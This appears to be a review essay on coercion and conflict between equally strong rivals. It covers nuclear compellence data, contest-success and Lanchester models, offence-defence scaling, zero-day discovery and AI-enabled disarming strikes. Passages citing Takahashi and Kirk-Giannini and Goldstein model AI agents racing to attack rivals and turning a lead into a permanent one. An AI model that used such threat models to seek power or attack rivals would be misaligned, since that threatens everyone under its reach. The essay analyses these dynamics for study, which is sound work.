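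The experiment supports the claim that strength weakens assurance, but it does not show that strength makes coercion fail. Cebul and colleagues suggest that more power could make coercion less likely to work for a coercer whose threats everyone already believes, because it would add little to the threat and still weaken the assurance. The participants were members of the public, not officials, and none read about two equally strong sides.

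Pauly calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma. When a coercer strengthens its threat, it becomes harder to believe that compliance will bring relief. A target may face several demands backed by the same punishment, so meeting one does not remove the threat. It may also face several coercers, and satisfying one does not stop another from punishing it. And a concession may reveal something that leads the coercer to demand more.

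That last fear helps to distinguish assurance from reputation. The conclusion of Pauly's book, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, draws on recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings and on the negotiations that ended Libya's nuclear programme in 2003. Both Saddam and Muammar Qaddafi made concessions after learning how much their coercers already knew about their secret weapons work. Learning this should have made little difference if their main worry had been a reputation for giving in. It mattered because they feared that complying would incriminate them. Saddam stopped making concessions once he decided that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions.

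Iraq and Libya were far weaker than the United States, so the Cuban missile crisis is a closer guide to how equals behave. President Kennedy threatened to invade Cuba, but he also offered a pledge not to invade if the Soviet Union removed its missiles, and secretly offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Soviet archives indicate that Khrushchev was preparing to ask his colleagues to accept the pledge before he knew he could also get the missiles out of Turkey. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* concludes that the pledge decided the outcome, although Khrushchev would hardly have needed it without the threat of invasion.

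Parity may make such a promise easier to believe. Cebul and colleagues note that assurances seemed credible during the Cold War because a superpower that attacked the other risked its own destruction. A coercer that cannot safely attack is less likely to break its promise, but its threat is also harder to believe.

The American oil embargo against Japan in 1941 shows how coercion can backfire when the target sees no way to end the pressure. Japan depended on the United States for about 80 per cent of its oil. When it offered concessions in late August, Roosevelt responded with further conditions, then added ten more demands in November. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would continue whatever they did, and they chose war against a country they knew to be stronger. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain that choice.

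### Whether nuclear weapons make threats more effective

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons add little to compellent threats. The weapons are useless for freeing hostages and poor at capturing territory, and using them would do the coercer severe political harm. The coercer's own survival is rarely at stake, so its target has reason to doubt that it would accept that harm.

Under their strict definition, nuclear-armed coercers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other coercers 32 per cent. After adjusting for factors such as conventional military power and past conflict between the two states, they estimated success rates of 29 and 41 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Their evidence therefore suggests that nuclear weapons do not help a coercer, but it does not show that they make success less likely.

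Harder disputes do not appear to explain why nuclear states' threats failed. Only 51 per cent of these states' demands concerned territory or leadership, which targets usually value most, compared with 72 per cent of demands by non-nuclear states. The United States failed to make North Korea release the ship *Pueblo* in 1968, or Iran release its embassy hostages in 1979, although neither target would have had to give up much of material value. A statistical model that estimated both whether a state would make a threat and whether the threat would work gave similar results.

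Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal reached a different conclusion in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), a study of 36 international crises involving nuclear-armed states. According to Downes and Glaser, they found that a state with nuclear weapons was more likely to prevail against one without them, but that this advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had them. Matthew Kroenig (2013) looked only at crises between nuclear states and found that the side with the larger arsenal tended to win.

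The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that about 85 per cent of the crises in the database that Beardsley and Asal used contain no coercive threat. The database records the rescue of hostages from the Congo in 1964 as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow. It also treats military victories as crisis victories. Nuclear weapons could help a state prevail in a crisis, perhaps by deterring its opponent from escalating, without making its demands more persuasive.

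Downes and Glaser object that neither side's statistics test nuclear threats specifically. They found a nuclear threat in only six of 50 pairs in the compellent threats data in which the coercer had nuclear weapons. They then did their own search, which included threats made in wartime, and found ten nuclear threats since 1945. They judge that three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to drop more atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. The success rate is therefore 30 per cent, but reclassifying a single threat would change it by ten percentage points.

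They explain this mixed record by how the target came to face the threat. If a crisis escalates step by step, a target that is weak or cares little about the outcome gives up early. By the time the coercer makes a nuclear threat, the two sides left are usually well matched in capability and commitment combined. A weaker state can therefore be a match for a stronger one if it cares more. The balance of power no longer predicts who will give way, because both sides took it into account when they decided to continue. The outcome depends instead on what each then learns about the other's resolve.

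A large nuclear advantage should help the coercer when the threat comes as a surprise, because the target has had no chance to back down beforehand. Japan in 1945 is the clearest example, because its leaders did not know the United States had an atomic bomb until one destroyed Hiroshima. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) keeps this distinction between surprise and expected threats in its published version.

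Downes and Glaser argue in their draft that when two rivals can each destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, extra warheads don't help either side bargain, so the side with more at stake has the advantage. They expect that side to use its advantage rarely, because few aims are worth the risk of nuclear war. Kroenig disagrees about the warheads and holds that a larger arsenal still helps.

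### Whether strength helps more in deterrence

The record looks better for strong states when they try to stop a rival from acting. Paul Huth's *Extended Deterrence and the Prevention of War* (1988) examined threats made to protect another state from attack. According to Sechser, Huth found that these threats worked about 59 per cent of the time and that militarily stronger defenders were more likely to succeed. Vesna Danilovic (2002) found that such threats among great powers worked 50 per cent of the time. That may be the closest available figure for rivals of similar rank, though great powers can differ widely in strength.

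Both rates are higher than the 41.4 per cent for compellent threats, which fits the belief that deterrence is easier than compellence. Sechser treats the comparison as tentative, because states make the two kinds of threat in different circumstances. Successful deterrence is also hard to identify, because when a state does not attack, researchers often cannot tell whether the threat stopped it or it never planned to. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein argued that an earlier dataset by Huth and Bruce Russett counted many such cases as successes. But datasets can also understate how well deterrence works, because some of the most effective threats, such as the threat to fight back against an invasion, never need to be stated.

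## Fighting and outguessing an opponent of equal strength

A coercer whose threats fail can still turn to brute force, but an equally strong opponent can resist with just as much force. The attacker therefore needs an advantage, either a small lead in overall strength or a better choice of where and when to strike.

### How much a small lead is worth

Economists describe fights with a contest success function, a formula that converts each side's strength into its chance of winning. In the most common version, which the economist Gordon Tullock proposed, a side of strength *A* beats a side of strength *B* with probability

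p = A<sup>k</sup> / (A<sup>k</sup> + B<sup>k</sup>)

Two equally strong sides each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, whatever the value of the exponent *k*, which sets how much a difference in strength affects the outcome. A side 10 per cent stronger than its rival wins 52 per cent of the time if *k* is 1, 57 per cent if *k* is 3 and 72 per cent if *k* is 10.

The same exponent, *k*, determines whether a limited attack is worthwhile. Suppose an attacker destroys a tenth of an equal rival's strength. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 53 per cent if *k* is 1, but to 74 per cent if *k* is 10. The attack is therefore worth about 3 per cent of the difference in value between winning and losing in the first case, and 24 per cent in the second.

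Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argues that small leads matter a great deal in war, and that a side makes "an enormous gain" when its forces go from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. Tullock's formula does not quite capture this, because the steepest part of its curve always comes before the two sides are level. Hirshleifer's alternative depends on the difference between the two strengths instead of their ratio:

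p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−h(A − B)</sup>)

Here *h* sets how much each unit of difference in strength matters, and extra strength helps most when the two sides are exactly equal. With *h* at 0.04, a value Hirshleifer uses in examples, a force of 110 beats a force of 100 about 60 per cent of the time, and 1,100 beats 1,000 about 98 per cent of the time. Tullock's formula gives both pairs the same odds because it depends only on the ratio of the forces. Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to suit open battlefields where both sides have full information, and the difference formula to suit wars in which the loser can retreat to a refuge and the winner gets tired or distracted.

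The choice of formula also affects whether equals fight. Two rivals cannot both stay unarmed under Tullock's version, because the smallest effort by either would win everything, but they can under Hirshleifer's if the prize is small enough. If *h* is 0.04 and a unit of effort costs 1, neither side gains by starting a fight over a prize worth 100 to each. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the first spends about 66 and the second makes no effort. When both sides value the prize highly and about equally, no single level of effort is best, and each has to vary its effort unpredictably.

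### Lanchester's square law

The engineer Frederick Lanchester published a more extreme account of numerical advantage in 1916. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets it out for a battle between *R* red units and *G* green units in which every unit can aim at any enemy. Each red unit destroys *r* green units per unit of time, and each green unit destroys *g* red ones:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

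It follows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because the larger side has more units shooting and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

If 1,100 units fight 1,000 equally effective ones to the end, the larger side wins with about 458 survivors (√(1,100² − 1,000²)), so its lead grows from 100 to about 458. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) shows that if the two sides are exactly equal, both shrink towards zero and neither wins.

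A force can still easily beat an equal rival if it manages to fight the rival one part at a time. Suppose 1,000 units catch 500 of the enemy's 1,000 separated from the rest. They destroy those 500 and have 866 left, then destroy the other 500 and finish with 707. This is the mathematical case for the old military advice never to divide one's forces.

The square law holds only if units can aim. In hand-to-hand fighting, or when artillery fires blindly into an area, strength rises in proportion to numbers, not their square. Then 1,100 units beat 1,000 with only 100 left, and fighting the enemy one half at a time brings no benefit. MacKay suggests that tank crews spread out and hide because an enemy that cannot see them has to fire blind.

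Lanchester's equations leave out luck, which matters most when the sides are closely matched. Kearney and Martin (2019), in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, analyse a version in which chance decides which side loses the next unit, with odds that depend on each side's current strength. The table shows the results of their approximation for three battles, each with one side leading by 10 per cent.

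| Larger force against smaller | Chance that the larger force wins |
|---|---|
| 11 against 10 | 65% |
| 110 against 100 | 88% |
| 1,100 against 1,000 | 99.99% |

Good and bad luck mostly cancel out in a large battle, so the side that starts with more units wins, but they often don't cancel out in a small one. A rivalry that depends on a few big projects may be more like a battle of 11 units against 10 than one of 1,100 against 1,000, even if it involves enormous sums of money. When two equal sides of 1,000 units fight, one eventually gets ahead by luck and wins, with about 187 survivors on average.

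Real battles fit these equations poorly. Researchers have tried to estimate how much numbers matter from data on Kursk, the Ardennes and other battles, but MacKay reports that the best-fitting values vary too widely for such models to be much use in predicting a particular battle. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) still calls the match between simulations and documented outcomes unsatisfactory. Lanchester's law explains why concentration helps, but it is not good evidence that a 10 per cent lead would decide a real war.

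Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, doubts that small leads are decisive when AI agents try to outwit each other. The computing power needed to solve many planning problems grows very fast with their size, so extra computing power brings only a little extra foresight. For example, if each move multiplies the possibilities by ten, an agent with ten times the computing power can look just one move further ahead. Takahashi concludes that an agent would need orders of magnitude more computing power than its rivals to be safe from being outsmarted.

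Takahashi does allow that a small lead could become permanent in one case, where an agent gets ahead by luck and uses the time before its rivals catch up to gain technology or resources that put it out of their reach. This account is compatible with Lanchester's law, which covers a single open battle fought to destruction, whereas Takahashi considers countering every move a rival might make. An agent with a modest lead could win one battle and still leave its rival with many ways to respond.

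### Why a richer side may gain nothing by fighting

So far each side's strength has been fixed. In practice, a state decides how much of its wealth to spend on fighting, and a poorer state may spend a larger share. Hirshleifer (1991) observes in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller contestants often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have more to gain from fighting over the rich side's wealth than from producing more of their own.

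In a simple example, one side has resources of 120 and the other has 80. Each divides its resources between production and fighting, and the two then share their total output by Tullock's formula. With *k* at 1, each side's best choice is to spend 50 on fighting, which leaves the richer side producing 70 and the poorer side 30. Because they fight with equal strength, each gets 50. The richer side started with 60 per cent of the resources but gets only half of the income.

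The paradox disappears if fighting is decisive enough. With *k* at 10, the poorer side puts all 80 into fighting and the richer side puts in about 88. The richer side then takes about 72 per cent of total production, which is more than its original 60 per cent share of resources. But total production falls from 100 with *k* at 1 to about 32, so both sides are worse off.

An agent with slightly more resources than its rival cannot assume that it will be stronger in a fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, note that a more productive party can end up with a smaller share of output or power. The more productive side gives up more output when it diverts resources to fighting.

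In most models of a single fight, the two sides fight hardest when they are equally strong. *Fighting Against the Odds* reverses this result for contests in which the winner also gains an advantage in future fights, as a government does when it controls the army and police. Each victory is then worth more, so very unequal sides may fight long and hard, particularly if the winner expects to keep its lead.

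### The offence–defence balance

Even when two sides are equally strong, attacking may be easier or harder than defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, define the offence–defence balance as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. This balance depends on the goal and the kind of conflict. A state may find it hard to conquer a neighbour's territory but easy to break into the neighbour's computers.

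The offence-defence balance is usually measured as a ratio of costs. If a state has to spend $3 million to defeat a rival that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998) compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to capture territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe also measure how well an attacker can expect to do at a given ratio of spending. For rivals of equal strength, the useful case is the one where both sides spend the same.

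Critics doubt that anyone can measure the offense-defense balance. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) reviews the dispute. Some scholars have replaced cost ratios with more concrete measures, such as the number of attackers lost for each defender or for each piece of territory taken. Others disagree about which factors to include. Some count only technology, because they think mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Others add geography, the size of forces and domestic politics, but their opponents reply that a theory with so many factors can explain any outcome.

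A more basic objection is that most weapons are useful for both attack and defense, so a government can use a defensive force to attack whenever it likes. Glaser and Kaufmann think critics exaggerate how hard it is to measure the offense-defense balance. Blagden accepts that a state's weapons are poor evidence of its intentions, but argues that the balance still matters because it affects whether a state that already wants to attack expects to succeed.

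Death rates in war cannot settle how often the balance between offense and defense changes. Some writers argue that it rarely changes because death rates show no long-run trend, but *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths do not measure the balance. For example, a country that surrenders at once suffers few deaths even though its attacker had every advantage.

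### How the balance shifts as both sides grow

Even if two rivals remain equal, attacking may become easier or harder as both spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe show this with an invasion model. The attacker secretly chooses where to strike, so the defender does best to spread its troops evenly along the front, while the attacker concentrates as many as it can in a few places.

In the example below, the front has ten sectors, each with room for at most 10,000 troops from each side. The attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it has to overcome.

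| Troops on each side | Defenders in each sector | Sectors attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

When two armies are equal in size and defenders have a two-to-one advantage wherever they meet, the attacker still breaks through until both armies are large enough for the defender to hold the whole front. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and the Normandy landings are one of their examples. The Allies ran a long deception campaign that made the Germans guard many possible landing sites, so the Allies met fewer defenders at the beaches they chose. With much larger forces on both sides, Germany might have been able to defend every plausible site.

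The pattern holds only if the defender can cover everything. Missile defence may never reach that point, because interceptors get in one another's way. If each interceptor stops its target half the time, and every missile that gets through hits, then ten missiles against ten interceptors produce five hits and 100 against 100 produce 50, so equal growth only helps the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might be able to fill the space around a target, since drones can hover and coordinate, but they regard this as far from certain.

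### Finding and fixing software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side finds some of them at random. If each finds ten, they will have one in common on average, so the attacker has nine it can use. That number rises to 25 if each finds 50, then falls to nine if each finds 90 and to zero if each finds all 100.

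Better tools for finding software flaws have the same effect as both sides searching harder, so they should help attackers at first and defenders later. Further improvement starts to favor defenders when each side can find half the flaws. That point comes sooner if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, which is plausible for rivals that use similar AI models. It may never come if programmers add new flaws faster than defenders find the old ones.

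Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so defenders' searches barely reduce the flaws attackers can use. Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) supports this claim but doesn't settle it. The model predicts such a low overlap between the two sides' discoveries when both have found only a small share of the flaws, and at that stage better tools help attackers.

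The model also assumes that a defender fixes a flaw as soon as they find it. In practice, someone has to write a repair and users have to install it, and attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. If better tools find flaws faster than defenders can repair them, those tools will take longer to favour the defender.

Published counts of flaws can't show which side is ahead overall, because they leave out the flaws that only attackers have found. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) expect attackers to have a natural advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than defending a whole system. They also describe the balance between harmful and protective uses of AI as unclear and contested.

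### Racing to prepare an attack or a defence

Some attacks work only if they arrive before the defender is ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this for two advanced AI systems, one of which starts a little earlier than the other, but the arithmetic fits any two rivals. The earlier side needs a certain time to develop an attack. The later side starts after a lag and then needs time to develop a defence. The attack succeeds if

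attack time < lag + defence time

An attacker that needs 30 days to prepare beats a defender that needs 20 but starts 15 days later. If the two start together, the defender is ready ten days before the attacker. At exact parity neither side starts late, so the result depends only on whether attacks or defences take longer to prepare.

A short lag can matter a lot when attack and defence take similar amounts of time. Suppose each takes an average of 30 days, with a standard deviation of ten days. If both start together, the attack arrives first half the time. If the defence starts 15 days later, the attack arrives first about 86 per cent of the time.

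Slowing both sides down can help the defender. In an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, an attack takes 100 days and a defence takes 50, but the defender starts 51 days after the attacker, so the attacker wins by one day. If a shortage of resources makes both tasks take 50% longer, the attack needs 150 days and the defender is ready after 126. The shortage lengthens both tasks but not the attacker's head start, so the head start matters less.

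The attacker may also choose to hold back. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It should attack if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If the rival would retaliate so severely that failure was worth −100, the required chance would rise to 80 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an agent has less reason to attack, and more reason to defend itself, if it is unsure whether it is ahead or has several rivals.

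The model implies that attacks will be common unless failure is very costly, but this conclusion depends on strong assumptions: a successful attack disables the rival permanently, a completed defence stops every later attack, and the two sides cannot bargain. The justification for ruling out bargaining is Fearon's argument about hidden information and broken promises. The model is most plausible for a sudden cyberattack and much less so for a war in which both sides adapt as they fight.

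### Predicting an opponent that can predict back

An attacker that cannot overpower an equally capable rival will also find it hard to outguess, because the rival can work out the attacker's best plan and prepare for it. Bowling and Veloso (2011), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, use rock-paper-scissors to show that an opponent can exploit any fixed choice. A player who always chooses rock loses every time to an opponent who notices and plays paper. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, is for both to choose each move at random with equal probability.

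Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing an army, shows the same thing in a military setting. Two commanders with 100 soldiers each divide them among three battlefields, and whoever has more soldiers on a battlefield wins it. A commander who sends 34, 33 and 33 loses two battlefields to one who sends 0, 50 and 50. That division loses to 30, 70 and 0. Any fixed plan has a counter, because an opponent who knows the plan can abandon the most heavily defended battlefield and outnumber the defenders on the other two. Each commander therefore has to choose unpredictably, and with equal armies neither can expect to win more often than the other.

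Many methods of modelling an opponent implicitly assume that the opponent is less capable than the modeller. Fictitious play, one of the oldest, treats an opponent's past moves as samples from a fixed pattern and chooses the best reply to that pattern. This works well against an opponent that never changes, but an equal can run the same calculation, foresee the reply and choose the move that beats it. It can also create a false pattern and then break it.

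Bowling and Veloso note that if two players keep learning the best reply to each other and their strategies stop changing, those strategies must be in equilibrium. Neither player then has a predictable habit that the other can exploit. Real agents have limits that may keep them from reaching this point. For example, a robot that always stops when something comes too close has a habit that an opponent can use. Against an equal, studying such limits is likely to be more useful than trying to think one step further ahead.

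The same logic applies to hiding. Suppose a state conceals a project at one of ten sites, and its rival can strike three of them. If the state chooses the site at random, the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of hitting the project, however clever it is. If the attacker knows that the state uses one site 40 per cent of the time and the others equally often, it can strike that site and any two others and raise its chance to 53 per cent. The attacker has to be unpredictable too, because if the state learns which three sites the attacker will strike, it can safely put the project at another.

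If the state chooses its site truly at random, the attacker can raise its chance above 30 per cent only through better information, not better reasoning. If satellite pictures rule out five of the sites, the attacker's chance doubles to 60 per cent. The state can respond by preparing more sites, and with 20 of them the chance falls to 15 per cent. This works only if the sites look alike from outside and the state can afford them. Both conditions are much easier to meet for a small laboratory than for a project that needs its own power station.

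An attacker that misses can try again. If the state moves the project to a new random site after each round of three strikes, the chance of at least one hit in three rounds is about 66 per cent. But three rounds require nine strikes and give a rival of equal strength two chances to hit back before the last round.

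## What a capable rival can do in return

An attack on an equal can succeed and still leave the attacker no better off. If the attacker destroys a tenth of its rival's strength and the rival then does the same in return, their chances of winning are even again and both are weaker. The attacker gains only if the rival cannot retaliate or decides not to.

Between nuclear powers, retaliation can harm the attacker far more than the attack could benefit it. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, and counterforce means attacking a rival's weapons to take that ability away. If each side could still devastate the other after a first strike, neither can start a nuclear war without being devastated in return. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction.

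In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described how states protect their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The United States divides its weapons among hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks, while Britain relies only on submarines.

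### Why a disarming strike must be nearly perfect

If a rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has the same independent chance, *q*, of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is *q*<sup>100</sup>.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

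Destroying a larger arsenal requires even greater reliability. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by Pimpale, describes a secret American study from 1983 which found that the new MX missile might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. If the attacks had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each silo, about 14 would have survived. A 90 per cent chance of destroying every silo would have required a chance above 99.99 per cent for each one. The Soviet Union also had missile submarines.

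How sure the attacker needs to be depends on what it stands to lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike pays:

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here V is the value of a successful strike, I is the cost of launching it, π is the chance that it succeeds and D is the damage from retaliation if it fails. If launching costs almost nothing and retaliation would do ten times as much damage as success is worth, the strike needs a 91 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile. If retaliation would do a hundred times as much, it needs a 99 per cent chance. To destroy all of a rival's 100 launchers with that probability, the attacker needs about a 99.99 per cent chance of destroying each one.

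The formula counts one surviving missile and ninety as the same failure. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that specialists disagree about whether the number matters. Most academics think that if even 10 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would make any talk of winning meaningless. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. That view makes most sense for a government that already expects a nuclear attack, since a government still deciding whether to start a war can keep all its cities by holding back.

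### Command systems and missile defence

The table assumes that launchers fail independently, but launchers that depend on the same command system could all fail together. Suppose a cyberattack on that system has a 95 per cent chance of blocking every launch and a 5 per cent chance of blocking none. An average of five launchers in 100 remain usable, as in the table, but the attacker's chance of disabling all 100 is now 95 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent.

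Nuclear states try to avoid a single point of failure. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems according to Lalwani, and more than 250 according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may order the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to retaliate if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken these networks, but mainly to delay a response while the attacker hunts for weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) describes the American network's move from analogue to digital technology. If formerly separate systems come to use the same software, a flaw in it could affect all of them.

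Missile defence can stop missiles that survive the first strike. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers with one missile each, the strike destroys 95 per cent of the launchers, and the defence stops 98 per cent of the remaining missiles. Each of the original 100 missiles then has a one in a thousand chance of getting through. The chance that none gets through is 90 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent without the defence.

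Present missile defences are far too small to stop a large retaliatory strike. The United States has 44 interceptors, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting. Firing five at every incoming missile would stop about 98 per cent of them if the misses were independent, but 44 interceptors would be enough for only eight missiles. One surviving submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. An enemy can also add decoys, which usually cost less than interceptors, or avoid the defences by smuggling a bomb into a port.

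### Whether AI could find every weapon

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage. In his account, AI systems would use advanced sensors to locate a rival's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that any state could become certain enough to try. Submarines are the hardest target, because radar barely works through seawater and the newest boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and wake-detecting satellites to find them. But a state can confuse the search by playing submarine recordings underwater, and can sabotage sensors near its coast. Missile trucks can hide under netting, travel among decoys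 or drive faster. Many of these countermeasures are cheap and simple, so a state can protect its weapons without matching the attacker's AI.

The attacker also cannot rehearse realistically. If it tests malicious software on a rival's real command network, the rival may think a war has begun, and a simulation is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a secret system. Even if realistic trials were possible, the attacker would need about 3,000 consecutive successes to be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate was below one in a thousand. Winter-Levy and Lalwani ask whether a president would risk the country on an AI system's assurance that it had found every Chinese weapon and recognised every decoy.

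Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Fearon argues that AGI will allow neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence, because a defender can randomise its movements and keep vital systems off any network. AI may even help the side that is hiding. The Modern War Institute describes underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature, and Lonergan cites Edward Geist's argument that AI will be more useful for deception than for detecting it.

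### The case that AI could make a disarming strike affordable

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that nuclear arsenals have stayed safe because destroying them would be too expensive, though physically possible. A successful attacker would have to prevent the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons. By the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the intellectual work of building military equipment, cutting its cost by a factor of ten.

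A state with this advantage could afford radar satellites that detect submarines' wakes, laser satellites that see up to 200 metres below the surface, underwater drones that follow the submarines the satellites find, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make it easier for leaders to consider.

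The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, meaning how much one side must spend to cancel out each dollar spent by the other. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defence is hopeless. Building defences would make sense if the interceptor cost only $100,000, but that would take a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction Pimpale predicts would bring it down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

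The accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale cites, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, suggest an even smaller saving. Research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of their spending, so eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects parts to become cheaper too. For example, a star tracker, the sensor that determines which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its components may be worth a few thousand. Savings like this could reduce costs further, but the evidence does not establish a tenfold reduction across a whole weapons programme.

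### How large a lead the attacker would need

Pimpale's argument applies to a state with a large lead. If AI made missiles and interceptors ten times cheaper for both sides, a missile would cost $100,000 and an interceptor $1 million, so defence would be as hopeless as before. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build a disarming capability, and puts the current American lead over China at seven months. A rival seven months behind could start building countermeasures long before the leader had finished. Pimpale thinks the lead could grow, because better AI speeds up AI research and states may become better at keeping secrets.

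Winter-Levy and Lalwani compare how fast AI improves with how fast the threatened rival adapts. If AI improves faster, the rival could be temporarily vulnerable. Something like this happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike. The rival would notice new satellites and interceptors, but it might not notice software that suddenly extracted more from intelligence the attacker already had, so software is a likelier source of surprise. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion, although an attacker would still need time to test new systems and persuade its leaders to use them.

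Adapting can take decades if it means replacing submarines. The AI company OpenAI describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By the time the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond what designers had expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The tenfold figure is an assumption, not a forecast, but the scenario shows why the speed of adaptation matters.

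*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on an online forum, argues that the United States probably could not disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its deterrent. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it could not use the time its weapons would give it. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm. These are informed guesses, not calculations, but they illustrate how a state's AI industry could eventually matter more to its security than the size of its arsenal.

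In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider what would happen if only one country had AGI. They leave open whether that country could disarm its rivals. If it could, it might demand tribute or annex territory. Otherwise, the other nuclear powers could still defend their homelands but would lose influence elsewhere.

Goldstein and Salib also expect threatened states to take dangerous precautions. A state might let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or set its missiles to fire automatically unless someone regularly signals them not to. It might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil and bring on a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent. An attacker's progress towards a disarming strike could therefore make war more likely even if the strike would never have worked. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*,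 Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

### Conditions for a decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals and keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition of it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination".

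Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposes a more practical test. A state must be able to stop every rival from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own, and it must plausibly be willing to do so. A weapon that its leaders would never use doesn't count. The state must also break at least one of the conditions that make retaliation a deterrent:

- The rival's leaders are able and willing to order a second strike.
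- Enough of the rival's weapons survive to carry it out.
- The retaliation would destroy something the attacker cares about.

The last condition can fail because the attacker has good shelters or missile defences, or because its rulers do not care what happens to their people.

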